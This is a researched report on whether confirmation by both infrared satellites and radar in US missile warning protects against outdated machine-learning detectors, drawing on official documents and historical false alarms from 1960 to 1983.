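# Does confirmation by both radar and infrared protect nuclear attack warning from outdated machine-learning detectors?

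## What is dual phenomenology, and what counts as confirmation?

In United States missile warning, dual phenomenology means seeking confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. These are normally infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars, which detect radio waves reflected off the missile. A satellite can detect the heat of a forest fire, but radar will show no object from the fire rising out of the atmosphere. A spent rocket stage falling back to Earth does appear on radar, but without a launch plume a few minutes earlier. An event that both sensors detect at the right place and time is much more likely to be a missile than one that only a single sensor detects.

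This arrangement has to work quickly because American planners have long wanted the option of launching land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. The White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner, quoted by the National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents, argued in 1959 that sensors able to detect Soviet missile launches would give enough time to ready American missiles and fire them before they were hit. Keeping that option open means deciding within minutes. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2019) described how the president might fail to respond to a real attack, or might order a nuclear response to a false warning. The corresponding sensor failures are a missing confirmation, in which at least one of the two sensors fails to report a real attack as an attack, and a false confirmation, in which both report an attack that is not happening.

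### From liftoff to the second report

A land-based missile fired from Russia at the United States flies for about 30 minutes, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee. As the report describes, satellites still detect the missile first, and radars detect it later.

Satellites detect a launch first because they watch from above. *Missile Warning* places the older Defense Support Program satellites about 22,000 miles up, in orbits that keep pace with the Earth's rotation. According to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, the newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detects a missile within minutes of liftoff. But the bright exhaust plume that these satellites detect lasts only while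 the motor burns, usually three to five minutes. After that, the missile coasts through space as a much cooler object.

A radar, by contrast, can follow a cold object as long as it stays in view, but it cannot see through the Earth. Cortino and Murphy list early warning radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, and none of them can detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

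By a rough estimate, a missile fired from the southern Urals at the American east coast on an ordinary trajectory would come into view of the radar in Greenland about ten minutes after liftoff. A body 800 km up is still below the horizon of any radar more than about 3,000 km away along the ground. The missile starts around 5,400 km from the Greenland radar, so it has to cover more than 2,000 km and climb to about 800 km before the radar can detect it. The radar in Massachusetts could not detect it until nearly twenty minutes after liftoff.

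| Minutes after liftoff (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | An infrared satellite registers the plume |
| 3–5 | The motor burns out |
| 10 | The missile rises above the horizon of the Greenland radar |
| Nearly 20 | It rises above the horizon of the Massachusetts radar |
| 30 | Impact |

So the radar report arrives about eight minutes after the infrared report at the best-placed radar, and much later elsewhere. That is a large part of the time available. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, allows at least five minutes for the launch sequence of an American counterstrike, which leaves at most 25 minutes for detection, assessment and everything else. On the figures above, waiting for the first radar report takes ten of those minutes. In a scenario the journal describes, an operator has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning.

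Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for some submarine-launched missiles. Coastal radars should detect those missiles soon after launch, so the gap between the infrared and radar reports is shorter too. Hart and Goldwater also pointed out that the first missiles from submarines could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. The whole warning system might therefore work for only a short time, after which a sensor needed to confirm the attack may no longer exist.

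### The warning chain

Strategic Instruction 534-16 is the fullest public account of how sensor reports become a warning. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, issued the 111-page document in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director goes through the text point by point in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. (Peter Hayes is not the Peter Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.) Hayes cautions that later orders may have superseded the instruction and that newer equipment may have replaced what it describes, but he considers the main design as relevant now as in 2011.

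The chain begins with detection, which means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. The next step, discrimination, uses features such as location and heading to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not. A Russian test launch across Siberia, for example, would be detected but then ruled out as a threat. Notification means sending these results to command centres by computer link or by voice.

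In the next step, assessment, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, judges whether an event is an attack on North America and warns both governments. Supporting staff correlate the reports and make a recommendation. If the responsible commander cannot make an assessment, the head of Strategic Command makes it instead.

Under the instruction, each of the first three steps has a rate of anomalous reports. Operators can trade that rate against how well the step is done, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Hart and Goldwater had made much the same point about the satellites. A system sensitive enough to detect every launch will also flag many things that are not launches, and they called balancing the two a continuing problem.

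In the instruction, dual phenomenology is mainly a measurement. "Warning coverage" reflects the system's ability to detect land- and submarine-launched ballistic missiles by dual phenomenology, and it is based on separate grades for infrared and radar. A sensor system's grade is red if it covers less than 25% of a defined threat area, yellow if it covers 25 to 74.9%, and green if it covers 75% or more.

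Two systems with green grades that each cover three quarters of an area could overlap on as little as half of it, and both can report the same missile only in that overlap. More importantly for learned software, the grade measures where a sensor can look, not whether its software would recognise what came into view, so a detector could go badly out of date while both grades stayed green.

Stereo coverage means that two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles, which fixes the missile's position in three dimensions and helps to characterise it. Units that provide regional warning need 100% stereo coverage of an area before they can rate their satellite capability there green. The second satellite helps against some errors, since a glint of sunlight that reaches one may well miss the other. But stereo coverage is not dual phenomenology, because both satellites measure heat.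 A real fire that resembles a plume may do so from both angles, so agreement between the satellites provides none of the independence that a radar would.

The instruction also sets different standards for different kinds of warning. Strategic missile warning, which bears on a nuclear response, must be unambiguous because it leaves "little room for error". Theatre warning covers missiles aimed at forces and allies within a region. Flight times there are so short that commanders have adopted "assured warning", which means reporting as fast as possible and accepting more false reports. A false theatre alarm may send troops to shelter unnecessarily, which is tolerable. Yet both kinds of warning rely on the same satellites and the same control station in Colorado, so one stream of infrared data has to serve both users who need certainty and users who need speed. Hayes notes that poor data or a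 fault in the shared equipment could affect both kinds of warning at once.

Hayes is also sceptical of the word "unambiguous", which recurs throughout the instruction. Real information usually arrives degraded, and Hayes thinks procedures that assume otherwise are likely to mislead.

### A rule, a practice or a measure?

Despite what the term "dual phenomenology" suggests, it is hard to establish whether anyone must have two reports before treating an attack as confirmed. Commentators often describe a binding rule. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, write that the US military requires two different sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory strike, but they cite no document for this. A contributor to the defence site Warrior Maven is just as categorical. Hays also uses the word "requirement",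 but for the warning rather than the launch, saying that early warning should rest on multiple independent sources to reduce false positives and give decision-makers more confidence.

The official texts are worded more carefully. Hart and Goldwater called dual phenomenology a "fundamental and critical design feature" and valued it as a cross-check on ambiguous data. Strategic Command's instruction uses it to define coverage. The wording closest to a rule is in Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive for the Space Force units that run the sensors. It describes the satellites and radars as separate and distinct systems that contribute to attack confirmation, and states that infrared warning outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". The squadrons must comply with the directive, but that statement describes what the satellites can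 provide. It places no condition on what the commander of NORAD may conclude or what the president may order.

On this evidence, dual phenomenology is a practice that engineers built into the system and that Strategic Command uses as a measure of quality. The evidence that it is a binding rule is weaker. The president alone can authorise nuclear use, and Hays points out that the United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would respond on warning, after the first detonations, or later. A stricter procedure may well exist in secret orders, but nothing in these public documents establishes one.

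People start responding before the second sensor reports. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, launch data during the Cold War went automatically to NORAD's complex inside Cheyenne Mountain, the director on duty there contacted sensor sites around the world, and the Pentagon's command centre opened a Missile Display Conference with the other command posts. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences of this kind between the start of 1979 and the end of June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America.

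If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and directed first steps to help the forces survive. Four took place in 1979 and 1980, one of them after a single radar reported a falling rocket body as a launch. The last level, the Missile Attack Conference, would bring in the president, but none had ever been convened by October 1980. Hays suggests that the threshold for involving the president may be lower than these levels imply, because SBIRS indications alone might be enough reason to wake the president. A report from one sensor can therefore set off considerable activity, including preparations that an adversary might notice, before any radar can confirm or contradict it.

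### When the detector learns from data

According to Hart and Goldwater, the warning process in 1980 began by comparing a new infrared signature with those the satellites had previously observed from Soviet missiles. Recognising a missile therefore already depended on a record of earlier ones, and this dependence matters more now than it did then.

Machine learning extends this dependence. A learned detector is software that derives its rule for telling missiles from other events from data, whereas engineers wrote the rules in older software by hand. Usually, engineers supply many recorded or simulated events, each labeled with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the software's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Such software is now entering the warning chain, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect that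 AI combining data from several sensors will reduce false positives and speed up confirmation.

A detector becomes stale when its training data no longer match what the sensor may now detect. This can happen without a software fault. If another country fields a new type of missile whose heat, radar return or flight path has no counterpart in the training data, the detector keeps applying a rule that fitted the old missiles. It may still perform perfectly on every test that uses the old missiles.

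The remedy is retraining, in which engineers fit the rule again on newer data and put the new version into service. The retraining interval is the time between one fielded version and the next. Each new version must pass recertification, the testing and approval required for changed warning software, before anyone may use its output. Hays describes certification for nuclear systems as a formal and rigorous process, meant to ensure that a system introduces no ambiguity, error or vulnerability even under attack. Repeating a large part of that process for every new version takes time and money, which gives the people responsible a reason to retrain less often.

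Dual phenomenology appears to allow an outdated infrared detector to stay in service longer, because radar relies on different physics and may catch what the infrared detector gets wrong. Parts of this reasoning appear in official and technical writing, but no one is known to have published the whole argument, so it is fairest to treat it as a reconstruction and not as anyone's stated position. The question is whether confirmation by both radar and infrared protects attack warning from outdated detectors well enough to justify retraining them less often. The hardest case for the argument is a novel missile type that misleads both sensors at once, because the radar would then repeat the infrared detector's mistake when operators were relying on it to correct that mistake.

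## Which parts of missile warning use learned detectors, and how do they become outdated?

The clearest public example of a learned detector in American missile warning is a filter that sorts infrared tracks. Radar has a partly learned classifier, but engineers built it mainly to help interceptors, and its role in attack warning is less certain.

### A filter for infrared tracks

Infrared satellites detect many hot spots that are not missiles. Ground software links successive hot spots into tracks, which are paths that one moving object could have followed, and nearly all of these tracks are false. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply about five real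 events a month.

Sodders wrote for Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, about a project called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. A team led by Anita McCorvey, whose office maintains the infrared satellite systems, proposed it for an internal competition in 2022 and won $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million. The defence company Northrop Grumman developed the software. According to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, the software handles tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, and Northrop planned to install it in the SBIRS ground stations.

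The filter's rule comes from logs of past operations. For each new track, the software calculates dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude, and uses them to classify the event as real or false. John Stengel, a Northrop director, also mentioned shape in an interview with C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, and described the learned patterns as profiles of proven characteristics. The older processing software stays in place, and the filter adds its classification to the existing chain. McCorvey told Sodders that data arriving too late are worthless, so the filter must often classify a track from its first moments.

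In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 false and real tracks, the team found it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. At the monthly traffic Sodders gives, an 80% cut would leave about 1,300 false events a month, or roughly 43 a day instead of about 215. Operators would face far fewer false events, but still about 240 for every real one.

Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the false events presented to operators, which suggests that some would never reach a screen. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system will still show a track that doesn't look like a real missile, labeled as such, and let the operator decide. If an outdated filter rejects a real missile and rejected tracks are hidden, nobody on the infrared side could notice the error. If rejected tracks are shown, an operator could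 overrule the filter, but would have to spot one wrong label among about 5,200 correct ones a month, possibly in less than two minutes.

It is unclear whether the filter is in use. Sodders expected operational acceptance, the formal step at which a unit takes over a system for daily work, by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced it since. Space Systems Command announced an acceptance for SBIRS dated 25 April 2025, but it was for mobile ground stations. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, because the Space Force has little reason to publicise every change to its warning software.

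### How much a clean test proves

The filter lost no real event in a test of 100,000 tracks, but it could only have lost the real ones, and Sodders does not say how many there were. If the test had the same mix as daily operations, with one real event for every 1,200 false ones, it contained about 83 real tracks.

If a filter wrongly rejects a fraction *p* of real missiles, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 83 real tracks and a loss rate of 3.6%, that chance is still about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean result on 83 tracks leaves open a true loss rate of up to about 3.6%, or one missile in 28. This is a rough independent estimate and not a Space Force figure. A handy approximation for the limit is 3/*n*, which also gives an idea of how much data a stronger claim would need:

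| Real tracks tested, none lost | Loss rate still possible (95% confidence) | Time to collect them at the 2023 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 3.6% | 15 months |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 46 years |

The team may well have added extra real tracks, since 83 examples are not many to learn from, and that would lower the limit. A filter of this kind normally gives each track a score and rejects those below a cut-off. If engineers choose the cut-off after looking at the scores, they can set it just low enough to keep every real track, so a record of no losses is weak evidence that the filter will keep the next missile's track. Sodders does not report whether the team tested the filter on tracks kept out of training.

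Real tracks can also accumulate much faster in wartime. Collins (2026), the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles at Israeli bases and cities on 1 October 2024. At the 2023 rate, that is about three years' worth of real events in one day. But Iran probably fired only a few types of missile, and launches of the same type resemble each other, so they are much less informative than the same number of launches of varied missiles. A filter retrained on that barrage might become very good at recognising Iranian missiles without improving much on anything else.

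The more serious limitation is that the 3.6% figure applies only to missiles from the same mix as the test. The true loss rate for a type absent from the test could be as high as 100% without changing the test result.

Northrop's Stengel told C4ISRNET that when countries modify their weapons or develop new ones, developers have to add them to the training scenarios. Before they can do that, someone has to know that the weapon exists and then obtain recordings or a good simulation of it.

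### A classifier for radar tracks

The US Missile Defense Agency has been giving the five early warning radars, known as Upgraded Early Warning Radars, new software called Advanced Object Classification. According to *Advanced Object Classification (AOC) 1.1*, the agency's October 2025 request for information from potential contractors, the software contains 37 algorithms and uses machine learning to improve its overall results.

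The agency does not specify how many of the 37 algorithms engineers fitted to data and how many they wrote by hand. The hand-written algorithms may each measure something about the radar return, with a learned component combining their measurements into a single class. This is a guess, but it fits the wording of the notice. At least part of the software depends on training data and can become outdated. Some of those data may come from simulations, since the agency asked contractors about their work with both simulated and measured data.

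It is also somewhat unclear how much of this software is already in service. The Defense Post's *US to Upgrade Homeland Missile Defense Radars Against Advanced Threats* says version 1.0 has been at select radar sites since the early 2020s, but gives no source for the date. The agency's notice refers to experience from "testing and fielding" that version, so it had probably reached at least one site by October 2025. But in April 2026 Collins described a test of the software at the Alaskan radar the previous summer, and said the agency was still awarding a contract to expand it and deploy it to all the sites. Collins called the test a huge success but gave no error rates, so the results can't be compared with the figures for the infrared filter.

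Whether the classifier serves attack warning or only interception matters more for dual phenomenology. Most of the evidence suggests interception. The upgrade is meant to improve classification in midcourse, the long coast through space when a missile's warhead, spent stages and any decoys travel together. The Missile Defense Agency also specifies that the upgrade must not change the format of the messages that the radars exchange with the fire-control system for American interceptors. In its budget document *Ballistic Missile Defense Sensors* (2019), the agency paid for object classification updates to these radars as part of missile defence, and described missile defence at the Alaska and Massachusetts sites as an addition to their existing missile warning and space surveillance missions.

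Still, the same radars do both jobs. Hill (2023), an earlier director of the agency, told Congress that they supply early warning, tracking, object classification and cueing data. None of these documents makes clear whether the classifier's output is also used in the attack warning sent to NORAD.

Basic attack warning probably doesn't require picking out the warhead from the objects around it. To confirm an attack, a radar has to show that objects are rising from roughly the right place on a path that ends in North America, and ordinary mechanics is enough to calculate where a ballistic object will land. Identifying the warhead matters much more to an interceptor, which has to hit it. Early warning radars are also poorly suited to the task. According to *Upgraded Early Warning Radar (UEWR)*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, they use a frequency band that gives wide coverage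 but rules out fine discrimination. They can begin to sort objects into threatening and nonthreatening, which leaves fewer for a higher-resolution radar to examine.

If attack warning relies on trajectories and not on the classifier, then the radar check on an outdated infrared filter currently involves little or no machine learning. That would be an advantage, because a calculation from mechanics does not go out of date in the way a learned rule does. But the advantage is limited, because nobody can calculate the target of a manoeuvring missile from its early path alone, and Collins told Congress that defenders must assume all threat missiles can manoeuvre throughout their flight.

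The division between warning and interception may also be weakening. The Space Force's Combat Forces Command has accepted the new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska for missile warning and tracking. Engineers designed this radar specifically to distinguish lethal from non-lethal objects, which it may or may not do with learned software.

The radar classifier may be easier to update than the infrared filter. The Missile Defense Agency wants version 1.1 to keep its classification data in a flat file, a plain table that the program reads, so that staff can change an entry without rebuilding it. The agency says it wants to respond rapidly to emerging threats without going back to the developer for software updates or assessments.

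Adding an entry for the new missile to the flat file would help if the software lacked only that entry. It might not help if the learned component had picked up a rule that fitted only the old missiles, because the new entry would leave that rule in place unless the file also contains the component's internal numbers. A change that bypasses the developer also gets one fewer check from the people who know the software best, so the government would need its own way to test the new entry before relying on it.

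### New ground software and new satellites

The Space Force is also building a new ground system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), to process data from its present and future infrared satellites. Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the second delivery on 23 September 2025. This delivery added data-processing software to hardware that the squadron had accepted in April 2024. According to Space Systems Command, SciTec developed the processing software, which runs on a framework built with Raytheon. Other parts of the programme cover command and control and the ground stations that relay satellite data.

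Neither command's announcement of FORGE mentions machine learning, so the announcements are not evidence that a learned detector has entered service. FORGE is relevant because it should make software easier to replace. Space Operations Command describes a modular system that allows continuous delivery of updates, and the government owns the architecture, which leaves more room for other companies to contribute. A learned detector running on FORGE could therefore be retrained more often than one built into an older ground station. Even with faster installation, engineers would still need data on the new missile, and the new version would still need recertification.

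The satellites that supply this software's data are also changing, which can make a detector outdated even if no country changes its missiles. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026 as it prepared to field its next generation of sensors. FORGE is supposed to handle SBIRS along with newer satellites in geosynchronous, polar, medium and low orbits. A satellite in low orbit passes much closer to a launch than a geosynchronous one 22,000 miles up, and it moves quickly relative to the ground, so the same plume will differ in apparent brightness, size and motion. A filter fitted to tracks from geosynchronous SBIRS satellites may not work on the new data, even for missiles it used to classify correctly.

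More sensitive sensors will also produce more false tracks, as Stengel told C4ISRNET. Some of those tracks will come from faint sources that older satellites never detected, so the training logs will contain no examples of them.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, has also complained that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current", according to a solicitation quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The unit wants software that merges data from many sensors.

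### How a stale detector goes wrong

An outdated detector can filter out a new type of missile as noise, report a new type of harmless event as a missile, or put a missile in the wrong class. Public documents do not record any of these errors in the infrared filter or the radar classifier, so the examples that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose that nearly all the real missiles in the logs climbed steeply and burned for at least a minute, while short tracks at low altitude were almost always false. The filter would learn to reject short, low tracks. Another country then fields a missile whose motor burns out early and at low altitude. The satellite detects the plume and the older software builds a track, but the filter labels the track false because it resembles past false alarms.

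The radar may detect this missile several minutes later, but its report will have no accepted infrared launch to match, just as with a falling rocket stage. The infrared filter's mistake therefore removes one of the two confirmations and makes a correct radar report look like a familiar kind of false alarm. An operator who could still see the rejected infrared track might connect it to the radar report, which is a good reason to keep such tracks on the screen.

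**A detector may report a new harmless event as a missile.** Some rocket boosters relight their engines on the way down so that they can land and be reused. A detector trained only on older logs would have no examples of a large rocket plume on a descending object, and it might report the landing burn as a second launch from the place where the booster came down. Space launches usually follow published schedules, so a person could often explain the event within moments. A harmless source that appeared without notice would be harder to dismiss, and an unfamiliar artefact from a new satellite could appear several times a day before anyone understood it.

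A country might build a new intercontinental missile around the first stage of an older regional one. For the first minute or two, its plume and climb would match those of the older missile, and a detector designed to classify launches quickly might label it regional. The launch itself would not be in doubt, but the report could first go to commanders responsible for theatre warning, which would delay the assessment of an attack on North America.

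The radar classifier could make a similar mistake after the motors burn out. If a new warhead reflects radio waves much as a known spent stage does, the classifier might label it nonthreatening. Data from the early warning radars help determine which objects a higher-resolution radar examines, so that radar might then examine other objects instead, even though its own software would have classified the warhead correctly.

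People will probably discover some of these errors much sooner than others. Operators see false reports and can investigate them, which soon gives engineers labeled examples for the next version. People also often notice a misclassified missile when it flies further than its supposed type can.

A missile dismissed as noise is much easier to overlook. If the operator accepts the filter's label, the log will record the event as a false track. The Space Force's filter learns from operational logs, so if nobody corrects the entry, the next version will train on data that labels the missile as noise, which would reinforce the error. In peacetime, other evidence will often expose the mistake, such as a government's announcement of the test or a radar track of the missile. This safeguard depends on the country testing the missile where others can observe it, so it doesn't help when the missile's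 first observed flight is an attack.

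## Has a second kind of sensor caught the first one's mistakes?

In the five best-known false alarms, a second kind of sensor probably helped correct another sensor's mistake only once, in 1995, and it settled only part of the question. In 1960 and 1983, people recognised a sensor's mistake without a second kind of sensor. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors were working properly, and the false reports came from computers further along the warning chain.

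All five were false alarms, and none involved a learned detector. Nobody has ever attacked a country with nuclear missiles, so there is no record of a second sensor failing to confirm a real attack, and no example of a real attack with a new type of missile. The false alarms do show which checks people relied on when they had only minutes to decide.

### Mistakes by a single sensor

On 5 October 1960, the early warning radar at Thule, Greenland, sent NORAD signals that indicated a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the signals gave a certainty of 99.9%. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising Moon. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, and by then the radar has sent out many more. Software that matches the echo to a later pulse will calculate a much shorter distance, which is probably why the echoes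 looked like missiles.

NORAD called Greenland and asked someone to check the radar, according to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that officers soon understood the report was false, but it doesn't give the time in minutes. They also had a political reason for doubt, since the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York visiting the United Nations. They had no infrared satellites, because the United States deployed those only in the early 1970s (National Security Archive, 2019). A satellite would probably have helped, since a moonrise produces no rocket plumes for it to detect.

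The radar's designers had not considered echoes from the Moon, so the 99.9% figure could only have reflected the possibilities they had thought of. A learned detector can likewise assign equally high confidence to something absent from its training data.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a Soviet infrared satellite system that had entered service only the year before reported several missile launches from the United States. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

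The system's designers had tried to prevent this error. Their satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Light reflected from clouds would pass through a lot of air before reaching the satellite, and the air would absorb much of it. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, believe that the detectors also had filters for the narrow infrared bands in which hot exhaust gases radiate most strongly. But that night the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection. It may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service.

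Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites, decided not to pass the alert to his superiors. He later told interviewers that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Forden's account includes no radar check, and one would have come too late to help. Forden and colleagues write that missiles launched from the American fields would reach the ground radars' horizon tens of minutes after the satellites reported the launch, and Forden thinks the whole alarm probably lasted less than ten minutes.

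So human judgement settled the matter, and it depended on how many missiles there appeared to be. Petrov had been told to expect a massive strike. If the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its own missiles by mistake.

The Soviet Union responded by putting more infrared warning satellites into geostationary orbit, apparently to view the same missile fields from a second angle, although Forden and colleagues suspect that watching the oceans for submarine-launched missiles was a more important reason. A second angle, like stereo coverage in the American system, helps prevent false alarms from reflected sunlight but not from objects that really are hot.

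### Mistakes by a computer after the sensors

On 9 November 1979, a software test caused NORAD's display to show a massive Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that the test simulated hundreds of launch messages from both radars and satellites, and that testers ran it on the live system instead of an off-line backup. Anyone who looked only at NORAD's display would therefore have seen what appeared to be confirmation by both kinds of sensor.

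The same attack appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local glitch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. All four were displaying the output of one computer system, so their agreement provided no more evidence than a single report.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded within the White House a report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Brown explained that officers caught the error because some sensor data went straight to the Pentagon and to the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Within 60 seconds, officers at both places noticed that these data did not match the attack shown on the NORAD display. The satellites and radars were working normally, and none of them had detected a launch.

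By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference took less than six minutes to conclude that the attack was not real. The Air Force history page *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes passed from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, but the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews went to their planes.

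NORAD never established exactly how the test data reached the live display. Hartinger, its commander, wrote that engineers could not reproduce the precise failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The next serious alarm came seven months later. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. Officers there called NORAD, where staff had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes, Strategic Air Command still ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Several minutes later, the Pentagon's display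 also began to show an attack.

Hart and Goldwater traced the fault to a chip in a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent such messages continuously to test the lines, normally with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display received its information by another route, and according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), it never showed the false data.

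Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the attack was not real. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence of launches made no military sense, and different posts were displaying different numbers. Only the first reason depended on sensors. If the chip had made every post display the same plausible attack, as the test data did in 1979, officers would have had to rely much more on the lack of sensor detections.

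Ending the alert took much longer than recognising the mistake. The threat assessment conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because crews were still following the procedure for such a conference. On 6 June the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it. New software failed to block the false messages, and bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

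One of the best-known stories about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a former White House staff member. He wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. According to Gates, a minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, but Forden puts that day's alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The story may instead belong to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.

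In both years the second sensor's data helped because they arrived by a separate path. A fault in NORAD's computers could alter any data that passed through them, infrared or radar, so a radar report that reached an officer only through those computers would not have protected against the fault.

The separate path was also incomplete. The infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four main command posts. Every other warning radar, including the northern ones that would detect land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD. Hart and Goldwater describe this arrangement, and so does *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval officer's thesis.

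Officers at Strategic Air Command could therefore check both kinds of sensor themselves when submarines appeared to be attacking. *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper, records that the direct Pave Paws data showed nothing on 3 June. But six minutes into that alarm, the display at Strategic Air Command also began to show 2,020 missiles reported by the northern radars. Officers could check those missiles directly only against satellite data, and had to rely on NORAD for the radar data. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers.

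### How far most alarms went

Marsh also obtained NORAD's counts of its conferences from 1977 to 1983. The routine conferences included those NORAD called because of changes to its sensors.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
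| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Officers evaluated 999 possible threats in seven years, but only six threat assessment conferences took place, and none led to a missile attack conference. The number of evaluations rose about sixfold over the period. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it doesn't mean that the equipment was getting worse.

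These early resolutions should not all be credited to the second sensor. Many of the events were probably real test launches that were plainly not heading for North America. When a display looked doubtful, operators at NORAD first called the sensor's ground site to ask whether the event appeared there too, which checked the computers and communications but not the sensor. Marsh also expected the first conference to begin before a second kind of sensor could report, so officers who ended one early may often have relied on one sensor's data and their own knowledge.

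The causes of four of the six threat assessment conferences are public. Computer faults caused two of them, in November 1979 and June 1980. (GAO lists another conference for 6 June 1980, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that officers kept the alarm below that level.) Marsh writes that the sensor sites had no indication of a launch in these conferences, which is true of the two caused by computer faults but does not fit the other two.

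The conference about the falling rocket body took place on 3 October 1979, after a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered the object as a submarine-launched missile. Of the four conferences, only this one began with the kind of error dual phenomenology should catch, but the alarm still reached the White House staff. Odom took the call at four in the morning, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). With so little time, officers could not wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm the missile before raising the alarm.

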